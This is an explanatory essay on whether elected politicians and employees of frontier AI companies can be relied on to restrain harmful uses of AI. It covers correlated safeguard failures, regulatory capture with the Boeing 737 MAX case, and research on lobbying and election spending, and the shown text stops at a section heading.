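# Can politicians and company employees be relied on to restrain harmful uses of AI?

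## The expectation and what it would take to rely on it

People who worry about harmful uses of artificial intelligence (AI) often name two safeguards that they expect to stop or limit those uses. Elected politicians can ban a use by law, and employees of AI companies can refuse to build what the use requires or can tell outsiders about it. These safeguards matter most at the frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind.

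Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued for leaving the hardest decisions to politicians. During a 2026 dispute over how the US military may use AI, he said that decisions on the most important elements of national security "should be made through a democratically elected process", as TechRadar's *'Find a way to work together'* reported. But he also pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026).

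Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the case for relying on employees in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They described current and former employees of AI companies as "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", but only so long as governments did not oversee the companies effectively. They were therefore denying that effective government oversight existed, at least in 2024, and Altman's position depends on such oversight.

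Many Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI but doubt that it can do so effectively. In a survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the February survey behind Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. The Next Web (2026) reported from the same survey that 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. Polls like these measure public trust, which can be higher or lower than the government and companies deserve.

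The safeguards would have to stop misuse by AI companies, governments and customers. A company could use its own chatbot to nudge millions of users toward opinions that suit the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed this danger in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), while admitting that it was awkward for someone in his job to raise it. A government could use AI to combine scattered, individually harmless data, such as a person's location, finances and search history, into a full picture of anyone's life, a use that Fortune (2026) described in its coverage of the Pentagon dispute. A customer with an ordinary subscription could use the model to help attack a hospital's computers.

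Different people could notice the harmful use in each of the three cases. Engineers would probably have to build the company's opinion-shaping feature, so some of them would know about it. Employees may never see what the criminal customer typed. In the government case, the politicians whom the public expects to forbid the use may have ordered it.

### The argument in four steps

Set out as an argument, the expectation runs like this:

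1. Politicians or employees will learn of harmful uses of AI.
2. Enough of them will want to stop those uses.
3. They will have the power to stop them.
4. They will act in time.

So politicians or employees will restrain harmful uses of AI.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. Each premise corresponds to a condition that any human safeguard needs to work: knowledge of the harm, the will to act, the power to stop it, and enough time. The same person, or people acting together, must meet all four conditions. If an engineer knows about a harmful use but cannot stop it, and a senator could stop it but has never heard of it, they become a safeguard only once the engineer tells the senator.

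Knowledge is scarce because the companies hold most of it. Hilton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how good their protective measures are and how large the risks are. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The law has since changed in the European Union (EU), where duties for the makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

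People may lack the will to restrain a harmful use of AI because of money or fear, or because decent people disagree about whether the use is harmful. Amodei worries that autonomous weapons could let a government turn on its own people, but he also thinks they have legitimate uses in defending democracies. An engineer who builds them may have no qualms about it. Legislators and regulators can also lose the will through regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's.

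An employee has the power to stop a piece of work by refusing to do it only if the work needs that employee. According to the replacement argument, it never does, because someone else will do the same job. Amodei gives a reason to think that AI itself reduces this power. Autocracies today depend on people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. AI tools need very few people to operate them, so a government that used them would be less constrained by those limits.

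Timing is the easiest condition to overlook, because a safeguard that worked late can look successful in hindsight. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its full duties for "high-risk" systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, so the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. The start date for one large group of these systems is now 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes how the same amendments also strengthened the Act by adding prohibited uses and giving the EU's AI Office a larger part in enforcement.

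### Who decides

A frontier AI company's executives, and the board above them, have formal authority over what it builds and sells. OpenAI says that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. A Foundation safety committee can halt the release of a model, under terms that Delaware's attorney general secured when the company restructured. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported those terms, and also that the two boards had almost the same members and the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring, gives most weight to a different term, which requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. At Anthropic, stockholders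 choose some directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the others, who now form a majority. Anthropic designed the Trust as a group of five people with no financial stake in the company. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and answers to its management. None of these arrangements gives employees a vote as employees.

A US federal law on AI has to pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, and then needs either the president's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a veto. Republicans controlled both chambers in March 2026, but AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) judged that an AI law would still need agreement with Democrats in the Senate. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from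 January 2027. The president will still be Donald Trump, a Republican. States can also pass AI laws, as California, Colorado, Texas and Utah have done, but Congress can displace those laws with a federal one (preemption). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described a House draft that would bar states for three years from legislating on how companies build AI systems, but let them regulate how people use those systems.

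In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both adopt it. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* describes how the recent amendments went through that process. The AI Act applies to any provider, including American companies, that places an AI system on the EU market or whose system's output people use there.

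Employees don't have a vote, but they can object from inside or leave. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses to a worsening organisation voice and exit. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported a case of voice in 2026, when nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter against loosening the limits on military AI. Managers can learn what is wrong from employees who object, but an unexplained resignation shows only that something is wrong. Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about the decline may leave first, and those who remain complain less. But in East Germany in 1989, mass emigration drove people who wanted to stay to protest for change.

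### Having worked and being dependable

One good example proves that a safeguard has worked, but it is very weak evidence that we can rely on it. To judge that, we need to know how often the safeguard worked when it was needed, and whether the next occasion will resemble the earlier ones. Examples are also a skewed sample. An engineer who speaks up may end up in the newspapers, while a team that had doubts and kept quiet leaves almost no record, so we can't calculate a success rate from even a long list of successes.

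How high the rate has to be depends on the harm. A safeguard that stops seven frauds in ten is well worth having, since courts and insurers can deal with some of the rest. For catastrophes, Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that only an extremely high level of safety is enough. If a single failure would be irreversible, the safeguard has to work every time it is needed, which becomes less likely as the occasions add up. If a safeguard works 90% of the time, to use an invented figure, and is needed on ten separate occasions, the chance that it works on all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

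The four conditions raise a similar difficulty within a single occasion, because all of them have to hold. Take invented numbers again, and let each condition hold 80% of the time, independently of the others:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

A safeguard whose parts each look fairly solid would then work about 41% of the time. For it to work 95% of the time, each condition would have to hold almost 99% of the time.

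That calculation assumes the four conditions are independent. Strictly, the second figure should be the chance that people have the will to act *given* that they know, the third the chance that they have the power given both, and so on. A public scandal may supply knowledge, will and political power all at once. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. For example, firm knowledge of a harm often arrives only after the harm is well under way, so waiting for it uses up the time to act. If each condition holds 80% of the time, the safeguard could work anywhere from 20% of the time, if no two conditions ever fail on the same occasion, to 80%, if all four always hold or fail together.

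### When both safeguards fail together

People who doubt either safeguard alone may still be reassured by having both. Safety engineers call using several safeguards together defence in depth. The psychologist James Reason compared it to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up.

Suppose politicians and employees each fail to stop a harmful use half the time. (These rates are also invented.) If their failures are independent, both fail in a quarter of cases (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), and at least one succeeds in the other three quarters.

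Now suppose that some common cause, say secrecy, is present in half of all cases. When it is present, each safeguard fails 80% of the time, and when it is absent, 20%. Each still fails half the time overall, so that anyone who studied politicians alone, or employees alone, would notice no difference. But the chance that both fail is now

0.5 × (0.8 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.34

or about a third. If secrecy always disabled both and nothing else ever disabled either, they would fail together half the time, and the second safeguard would add nothing.

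The gap grows with more layers. Dung and Mai consider ten technical methods for making AI systems safe, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The same arithmetic applies when the layers are people.

At least three things could keep both politicians and employees from acting. Secrecy keeps legislators ignorant, and the confidentiality agreements that Hilton and colleagues complained of stop employees from telling them. Money can influence politicians through campaign spending and employees through company shares. A race with rivals gives both groups the same reason not to act, which is the fear of falling behind. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, used this argument against state laws, which in his view threatened to "jeopardize America's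 lead in the AI race", AP reported. An engineer can use the same argument against refusing a task.

Other causes weaken only one of the two safeguards. When a government wants a harmful use for itself, much or all of the political safeguard is lost, but engineers may still refuse. One safeguard can also help restore the other, as when an employee's disclosure gives legislators the knowledge they lacked. Determining how much the failures overlap in practice requires empirical evidence as well as arithmetic.

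A second safeguard may also weaken the first. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised this possibility about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He pointed to failures with a common cause, to shirking, where each guard leaves the job to the others, and to overcompensation, where people who feel better protected take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. With AI, a legislator might shirk by assuming that engineers would speak up if anything were badly wrong, while an engineer might assume that legislators have thought about whatever the law permits. Matthew Bunn, another scholar of nuclear security, replied that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards brings no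 substantial benefit.

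## Regulatory capture: what it is and how to recognise it

Legislators usually pass a law and leave an agency to write the detailed rules, inspect the companies and punish violations, so the political safeguard also depends on whether the agency is willing to use its powers. An industry that could not stop a law may still weaken it at this stage. People call this regulatory capture, but they also use the term for almost any regulator that disappoints them.

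Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define the term more narrowly, as an industry deliberately and repeatedly steering its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The industry can do this in the legislature as well as in the agency. Capture may produce rules that keep competitors out. It may also produce weak rules and idle inspectors, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They mention the preemption of stricter state rules as one way to bring this about.

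Suppose an agency plans to make every new AI model pass a certain safety test, but drops the plan after meeting the companies. If the companies showed that the test measured nothing useful, their influence was legitimate and the public gained from it. If the agency gave up because nobody on its staff could run the test, it was short of resources or incompetent. Officials may also have weighed the costs honestly and disagreed, and the sceptics won. The decision is capture only if the test would have served the public and the companies kept pushing until the agency gave way. These cases look much the same to an outsider, who sees only that the agency met the companies and then dropped the test.

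### Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs

The best-known theory of how industries influence regulation comes from the economist Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil. It raised the cost of petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year, though the industry would have gained as much from a cash payment of $2.5 billion.

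There were about 200 million Americans at the time. If we imagine that 100 firms shared the benefit equally, the stakes were:

- cost to each person: $5 billion ÷ 200 million = $25 a year
- gain to each firm: $2.5 billion ÷ 100 = $25 million a year

A citizen who spent an evening studying the quota and writing to a senator would have given up time worth much of that $25, and the letter would almost certainly have changed nothing. A firm could spend $1 million a year on lobbyists and still profit if they raised its chance of keeping the quota by more than four percentage points. A hundred firms can also organise far more easily than 200 million consumers. Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). So the quota could survive even though it cost the public twice what it gave the industry.

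Stigler also explained that the oil companies preferred a quota to a cash subsidy because they would have had to share the subsidy with every new company that entered the business. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry, and pointed out that the agency regulating American airlines had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's statistical evidence came from the limits that all the states put on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. He found that the limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railway journeys were long, since trucks threatened the railways mainly on short hauls. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with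 the railway.

The Texas and Louisiana rules are hard to explain without the railways. But Stigler also thought that researchers should infer the true purpose of a regulation from its effects. Carpenter and Moss object that every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for a group that gained will find one. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that this reasoning risks becoming a tautology. A reply to Stigler in ProMarket went further and argued that industry does not acquire most regulation. On this view, it nearly always matters a great deal whether regulators believe that a rule will have good consequences, so we should ask where they get their beliefs.

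### Information, jobs and outlook

Regulators get much of their information from the companies they regulate. In finance, as the CFA Institute observed, firms know more than their clients or regulators, so regulators need frequent contact with them to do their work. It is hard to judge objectively whether such a relationship is essential or corrupting. The AI industry has all three features that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as making capture more likely: rapid innovation, an information advantage over regulators, and concentrated resources.

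A company can exploit its advantage without lying. It can withhold what it knows, overwhelm an agency with more technical material than the staff can read, or steer the discussion to topics where it is bound to win. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compared this last tactic to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

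The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the industries it regulates. A company that hires a former official may be paying for expertise or for contacts. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen separated the two in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) by studying American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's expertise stayed the same but the contact lost its value. The revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by 24% immediately and stayed lower for a long time. It fell further if the senator had been powerful. So clients were paying for access to a particular politician. The study did not measure whether that access got them better laws.

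The prospect of an industry job could also affect officials before they leave. They might go easy on a future employer, or try to impress one by being tough. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for the EU's AI Act to treat companies like it more leniently. They also mentioned a top aide who left Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, to work for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Some interviewees did not see a major problem yet, while one thought such moves could eventually become as common as in the defence industry.

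Officials can also come to see the world as the industry does, even when they aren't hoping for a job or a favour. Kwak (2014) called this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. He began with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that defined late fees as interest, which meant Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Smiley lost.

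Kwak thought that banks had won over their regulators partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. According to ProMarket's summary, he argued that regulators are more open to the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, have higher status, or know them socially. This kind of influence, called cultural capture, is hard to detect because it doesn't require bad faith. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, admitted that the hard part was distinguishing it from ordinary ideology. A regulator could sincerely believe that sparing banks from fifty different sets of state rules would make credit cheaper, and that belief was not absurd. Researchers have also not settled on one meaning of the term. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 studies, found seven descriptions of it and ten proposed mechanisms.

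### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard of proof, which applies to cultural capture as much as to any other kind. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. state what the public interest is in the case, in a form that others could show to be mistaken;
2. show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry acted with that intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

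Much of the famous evidence fails this test. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney, who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president in a letter not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision, though that supervision would be "almost entirely nominal", and to take the railways' view more and more as it aged. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only a prediction by one observer with a stake in the matter. They think that, among US cases, the old regulation of airline entry comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find the third part hard to prove.

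They accept that so high a bar will miss some real cases, and prefer this to finding capture where there is none, an error they consider far more common. That is reasonable for a scholar who is about to accuse an agency. But a lack of proof that an industry has captured an agency is not evidence that the agency is independent, so the same bar is less suitable for someone who has to decide how far to rely on it.

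Capture also comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation did not exist, or if legislators replaced it completely. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of the regulation, but the public still gains from having it. If a safety rule would have prevented 100 deaths a year but prevents only 60 because of the industry's influence, the capture is weak. Moss and Carpenter believe that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, and suspect that strong capture is far less common. This is a good argument against abolishing regulators, but it is less reassuring about catastrophic risks, because a regulator that does good on average can still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

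### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has never had enough staff to do every check itself, and has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some of them on its behalf. The FAA used to choose many of these employees individually, and they reported to it. A 2005 rule let approved companies choose and manage them instead.

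Boeing certified the 737 MAX under this system. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. In some cases, Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of safety concerns and did not pass them on. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions. In January 2021, in a settlement of a criminal charge, Boeing admitted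 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. As a result, airlines' pilot manuals did not mention MCAS.

Many people called this capture. The first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is easy to meet, since passengers want aircraft that do not crash and the law requires the FAA to put safety first. The second part is harder. The 2005 rule moved control of the checkers from the agency to the company, and when agency managers overrule their own engineers in a manufacturer's favour, the regulator appears to be drifting from its purpose. But delegation also frees an agency's few experts for the riskiest questions, and it did not seem reckless at the time. American passenger airlines went from early 2009 to early 2018 without losing a passenger in an accident.

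The record on intent is mixed. Boeing lobbied for wider delegation, and Congress granted it in October 2018, but the FAA had already certified the 737 MAX by then. Boeing's pilots deliberately misled the agency, but the officials they misled did not know about the danger, which is a different failing from knowing about it and being unwilling to act.

So part of the disaster came from deception, and the rest fits weak capture fairly well. Strong capture does not fit, since hardly anyone thinks passengers would be safer without the FAA. The label may matter less than the arrangement, in which the people best placed to find the fault worked for the company that stood to lose if they found it. Frontier AI companies also do much of the safety testing of their own models.

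### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who worked on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then employed by a company that develops general-purpose AI models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways in which industry can influence policy, and asked which were most relevant to AI. Six came up most often:

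| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or giving them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to prominent executives and engineers | 7 |
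| Media capture | Sponsored content and jointly hosted events | 7 |

Donations and gifts came up in only four interviews, though AI companies have since greatly increased their spending on elections. One interviewee gave an example of agenda-setting, in which companies tell policymakers that America must avoid regulating AI to win an arms race with China. Another described the influence of status, saying that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". No interviewee suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought they had with banking.

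Most interviewees did not believe industry had captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence it had. They mostly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed using regulation to hold back competitors. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews, so even the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test would be hard to agree on.

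The table shows the number of interviews in which each channel came up. It does not show how often companies use a channel or how well it works, and the list the researchers handed out may have prompted some of the answers. Informed outsiders can still report on dinners and private meetings that leave no public record.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, worked from news reports instead. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, then found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters and dated from around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The researchers drew the other 25 at random from their own collection of articles on this subject. Across all 100, the two most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation (in 16%) and that it is needless red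 tape (in 15%).

The results depend heavily on the set of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. These percentages don't measure how common either practice is in the world. Identifying the mechanisms was also difficult. Two people read each article independently. Before discussing their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They settled the differences by discussion and left out the instances they could not agree on.

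Birhane and colleagues also use "capture" more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. Their 27 mechanisms include exaggerating what a technology can do and disregarding existing law. A company that ignores copyright law may deserve a penalty, but this is capture only if the company also gets the authorities not to enforce the law. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or how the mechanisms affect regulation, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. Their list is useful for knowing what to look for, but their counts cannot support that conclusion.

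Neither study compares a policy with the one officials would have adopted if the companies had not tried to influence them. Both are therefore mainly evidence about the third part of the test, and only about the half that concerns what the industry did. To show that the industry's efforts changed a rule, researchers would need an event like the senators' departures, which removes the influence and leaves everything else unchanged.

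### When companies ask for regulation

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models and could revoke those licences. Readers of Stigler would have found this familiar, since licensing is the standard way to keep newcomers out. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for general readers, reported another suspicion of the time, that AI companies were stoking fear because a dangerous product sounds impressive.

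The economist Bruce Yandle had described this kind of politics forty years earlier, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to stop selling for the day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morals. In AI, the Baptists would be people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootlegger would be a large company that could afford a licence more easily than its rivals. The same company can also employ people who sincerely fear catastrophe.

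Wei and colleagues' interviewees had different views on why companies ask for rules. One thought that some companies really accepted that public safety should come first. Another suspected that large companies wanted the law to require what they were already doing, which would cost them little and force their competitors to catch up. A third doubted that companies wanted rules in order to keep out newcomers, because training runs that cost a billion dollars already do that. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, although the large ones have often used existing regulation to their advantage.

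OpenAI's later actions fit poorly with a plan to use licences to protect itself. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, and two years after asking for licences, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Wei and colleagues noted that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If this is capture, it is the corrosive kind, and the public request for licences may have served mainly to make the company look responsible.

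Accusations of regulatory capture can also be self-interested. *Reverse regulatory capture* uses its title as the name for opposing a regulation by claiming that industry is behind it. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. He was arguing against state AI laws that many other AI companies opposed. He may have believed the accusation, and he could even have been right about Anthropic's motives, but it did not show that the laws were bad.

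A rule can serve the public even if the company that asked for it stands to gain. Carpenter and Moss discuss the American limits on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile mill workers. Once the large mills had paid for the equipment to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they liked how the cost deterred new competitors. He may have been right, but the limits could also have lasted because the public supported them or because American laws are hard to change, and in any case the workers had cleaner air.

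Legislators therefore learn little from a company's motive for proposing a rule. They can learn more from the rule's details, such as whether it would force the company to change anything, and whether its burdens grow with the danger of a model or fall mainly on smaller rivals. Judging those details requires technical knowledge, and the companies still hold much of it.

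## What lobbying and election money buy

A company that wants to shape a rule on AI can pay lobbyists to argue its case to officials, or spend money on the elections that choose some of those officials. In return it may get access (a meeting with someone who can affect the rule), a legislator's vote, or inaction, where nobody introduces the bill it fears or a committee chair never schedules it. People who complain about money in politics usually have votes in mind, but researchers have better evidence about access. Inaction is the hardest to study, because a bill that nobody wrote leaves no record.

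### Access

In the summer of 2013 the liberal campaign group CREDO Action wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party and none yet a co-sponsor, and asked each office to meet about a dozen local supporters. All of these supporters had given money to political campaigns. In 64 of the emails, chosen at random, the group called them "local campaign donors". In the other 127 it called them "local constituents". Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, reported whom the offices offered:

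| Who would attend | "Donors" | "Constituents" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including those two | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 48.4% | 43.3% |

Calling the supporters "donors" had little effect on whether they got a meeting but greatly changed whom they met. The top row compares only eight offices with three, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

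The emails did not say that the supporters had donated to that particular member, though some staff may have assumed it. Others may have hoped for a donation, feared a donation to an opponent, or thought that donors cared more about the issue. The experiment could not distinguish these motives. It also provides very little evidence about policy, because only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group.

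### Votes

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns were spending about $200 million, while hundreds of billions of dollars depended on government decisions. If contributions bought policy, companies were passing up very large returns. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found the same puzzle three decades later. In 2000, defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. A company's political committee could give a candidate up to $10,000 per election cycle, but the average corporate gift was about $1,400, and 40% of the 500 largest companies had no committee.

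Their answer was that contributions buy few votes. They surveyed nearly 40 studies of contributions and voting in Congress, and in three out of four instances the money had no statistically significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the expected one. They also analyzed the scores from 0 to 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce gives House members for voting its way. Between 1978 and 1994, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees was associated with a rise of at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a rise of more than 30. When they compared each legislator only with the same legislator in other years, the effect of money disappeared. They concluded that most people give to campaigns much as they give to charity, because they care about the cause and can afford it. The average donor in 2000 gave about $115.

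Nearly all of this research used recorded votes, which a legislator's party and voters watch, so it would not capture a favour done quietly in committee. The money has also changed since 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision opened the way for super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. An investor who gives a super PAC $25 million may care about the cause too, but comparing that investor with a $115 donor is not very helpful.

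### What never comes to a vote

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues asked Washington lobbyists what they had recently been working on, and followed the resulting 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. On about six in ten, policy had not changed by the end. The side with more resources won only slightly more often than the other side. This is less reassuring than it looks because, as they pointed out, existing policy already reflects earlier fights in which wealthy groups had influence. If today's contest is even and the usual result is no change, those groups keep what they won before. The method also started from issues that somebody was lobbying on, so it could not detect a proposal that nobody dared to raise.

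In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about a proposed policy change, and checked whether the change happened within four years. They compared the views of people with middle incomes and people near the top of the income scale with the positions of major interest groups. When all three were considered together, the affluent and the interest groups each had a substantial influence on policy, and average citizens had close to none. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

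Newspapers reported this as proof that America was an oligarchy. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans mostly want the same things, which makes their influence very hard to separate statistically. Using the same data, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found in *When Do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the questions. The rich got their way on 53% of those, and the middle on 47%. Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that Gilens and Page's method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens by a wide margin. Their finding that interest groups influence policy has held up better than their finding that average citizens have little or no influence.

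In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) estimated how much companies gain from lobbying, using all the federal energy legislation of 2007 and 2008. She found that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but that the average return on the money was over 130%. As a hypothetical example, suppose a clause is worth $1 billion to an industry, and lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.3 percentage points. The lobbying would almost never change the result, but it would be worth $3 million on average, so an industry that spent $1.3 million on it would make a return of about 130%.

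Together, these studies suggest that money gets a company a better hearing from lawmakers. That hearing seems seldom to change votes on issues where voters and parties already hold firm views, but even a small increase in the chance of a favorable outcome can be well worth the money. The studies also suggest that those who prefer existing law start with an advantage, so an AI company that wants to avoid a new federal rule has a much easier task than the legislators who want to pass one.

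### What AI companies spend on lobbying

The largest technology companies spent $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress in the first quarter of 2026, according to an advocacy group's figure reported in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026). If that is an average over all 90 days, the total for the quarter was about $20 million. The specialist AI companies started lobbying later and on a smaller scale. In federal disclosures for 2024, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000.

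Companies must disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they lobby on, but not how much goes to each subject. A company like Amazon also lobbies on taxes, labour and delivery drones, so outsiders can't tell how much of its total is for AI. The disclosures also leave out the AI industry's election spending, which has grown much faster than its lobbying spending.

### The crypto industry's example

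The AI industry copied its election strategy from cryptocurrency companies, whose main super PAC is Fairshake. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $132.9 million of crypto spending on the 2024 congressional elections. The largest share, $40.1 million, went into the Ohio Senate race. Sherrod Brown, a Democratic critic of crypto, lost that race, and Fairshake immediately claimed credit for his defeat.

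The strategy combined a few expensive attacks with many small gifts. Attacks on opponents like Brown warned other legislators what might happen to them. The gifts rewarded friends in both parties and, because they went to candidates who were almost certain to win, gave the super PAC an impressive record. Its advertisements avoided the subject of cryptocurrency. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) credited this campaign with a 2025 law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. The law might have passed anyway, because the 2024 elections also gave the White House and both chambers of Congress to a party that was friendlier to the industry. The industry's next big bill stalled in September 2026, short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, according to IBTimes UK (2026).

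### Leading the Future and Public First

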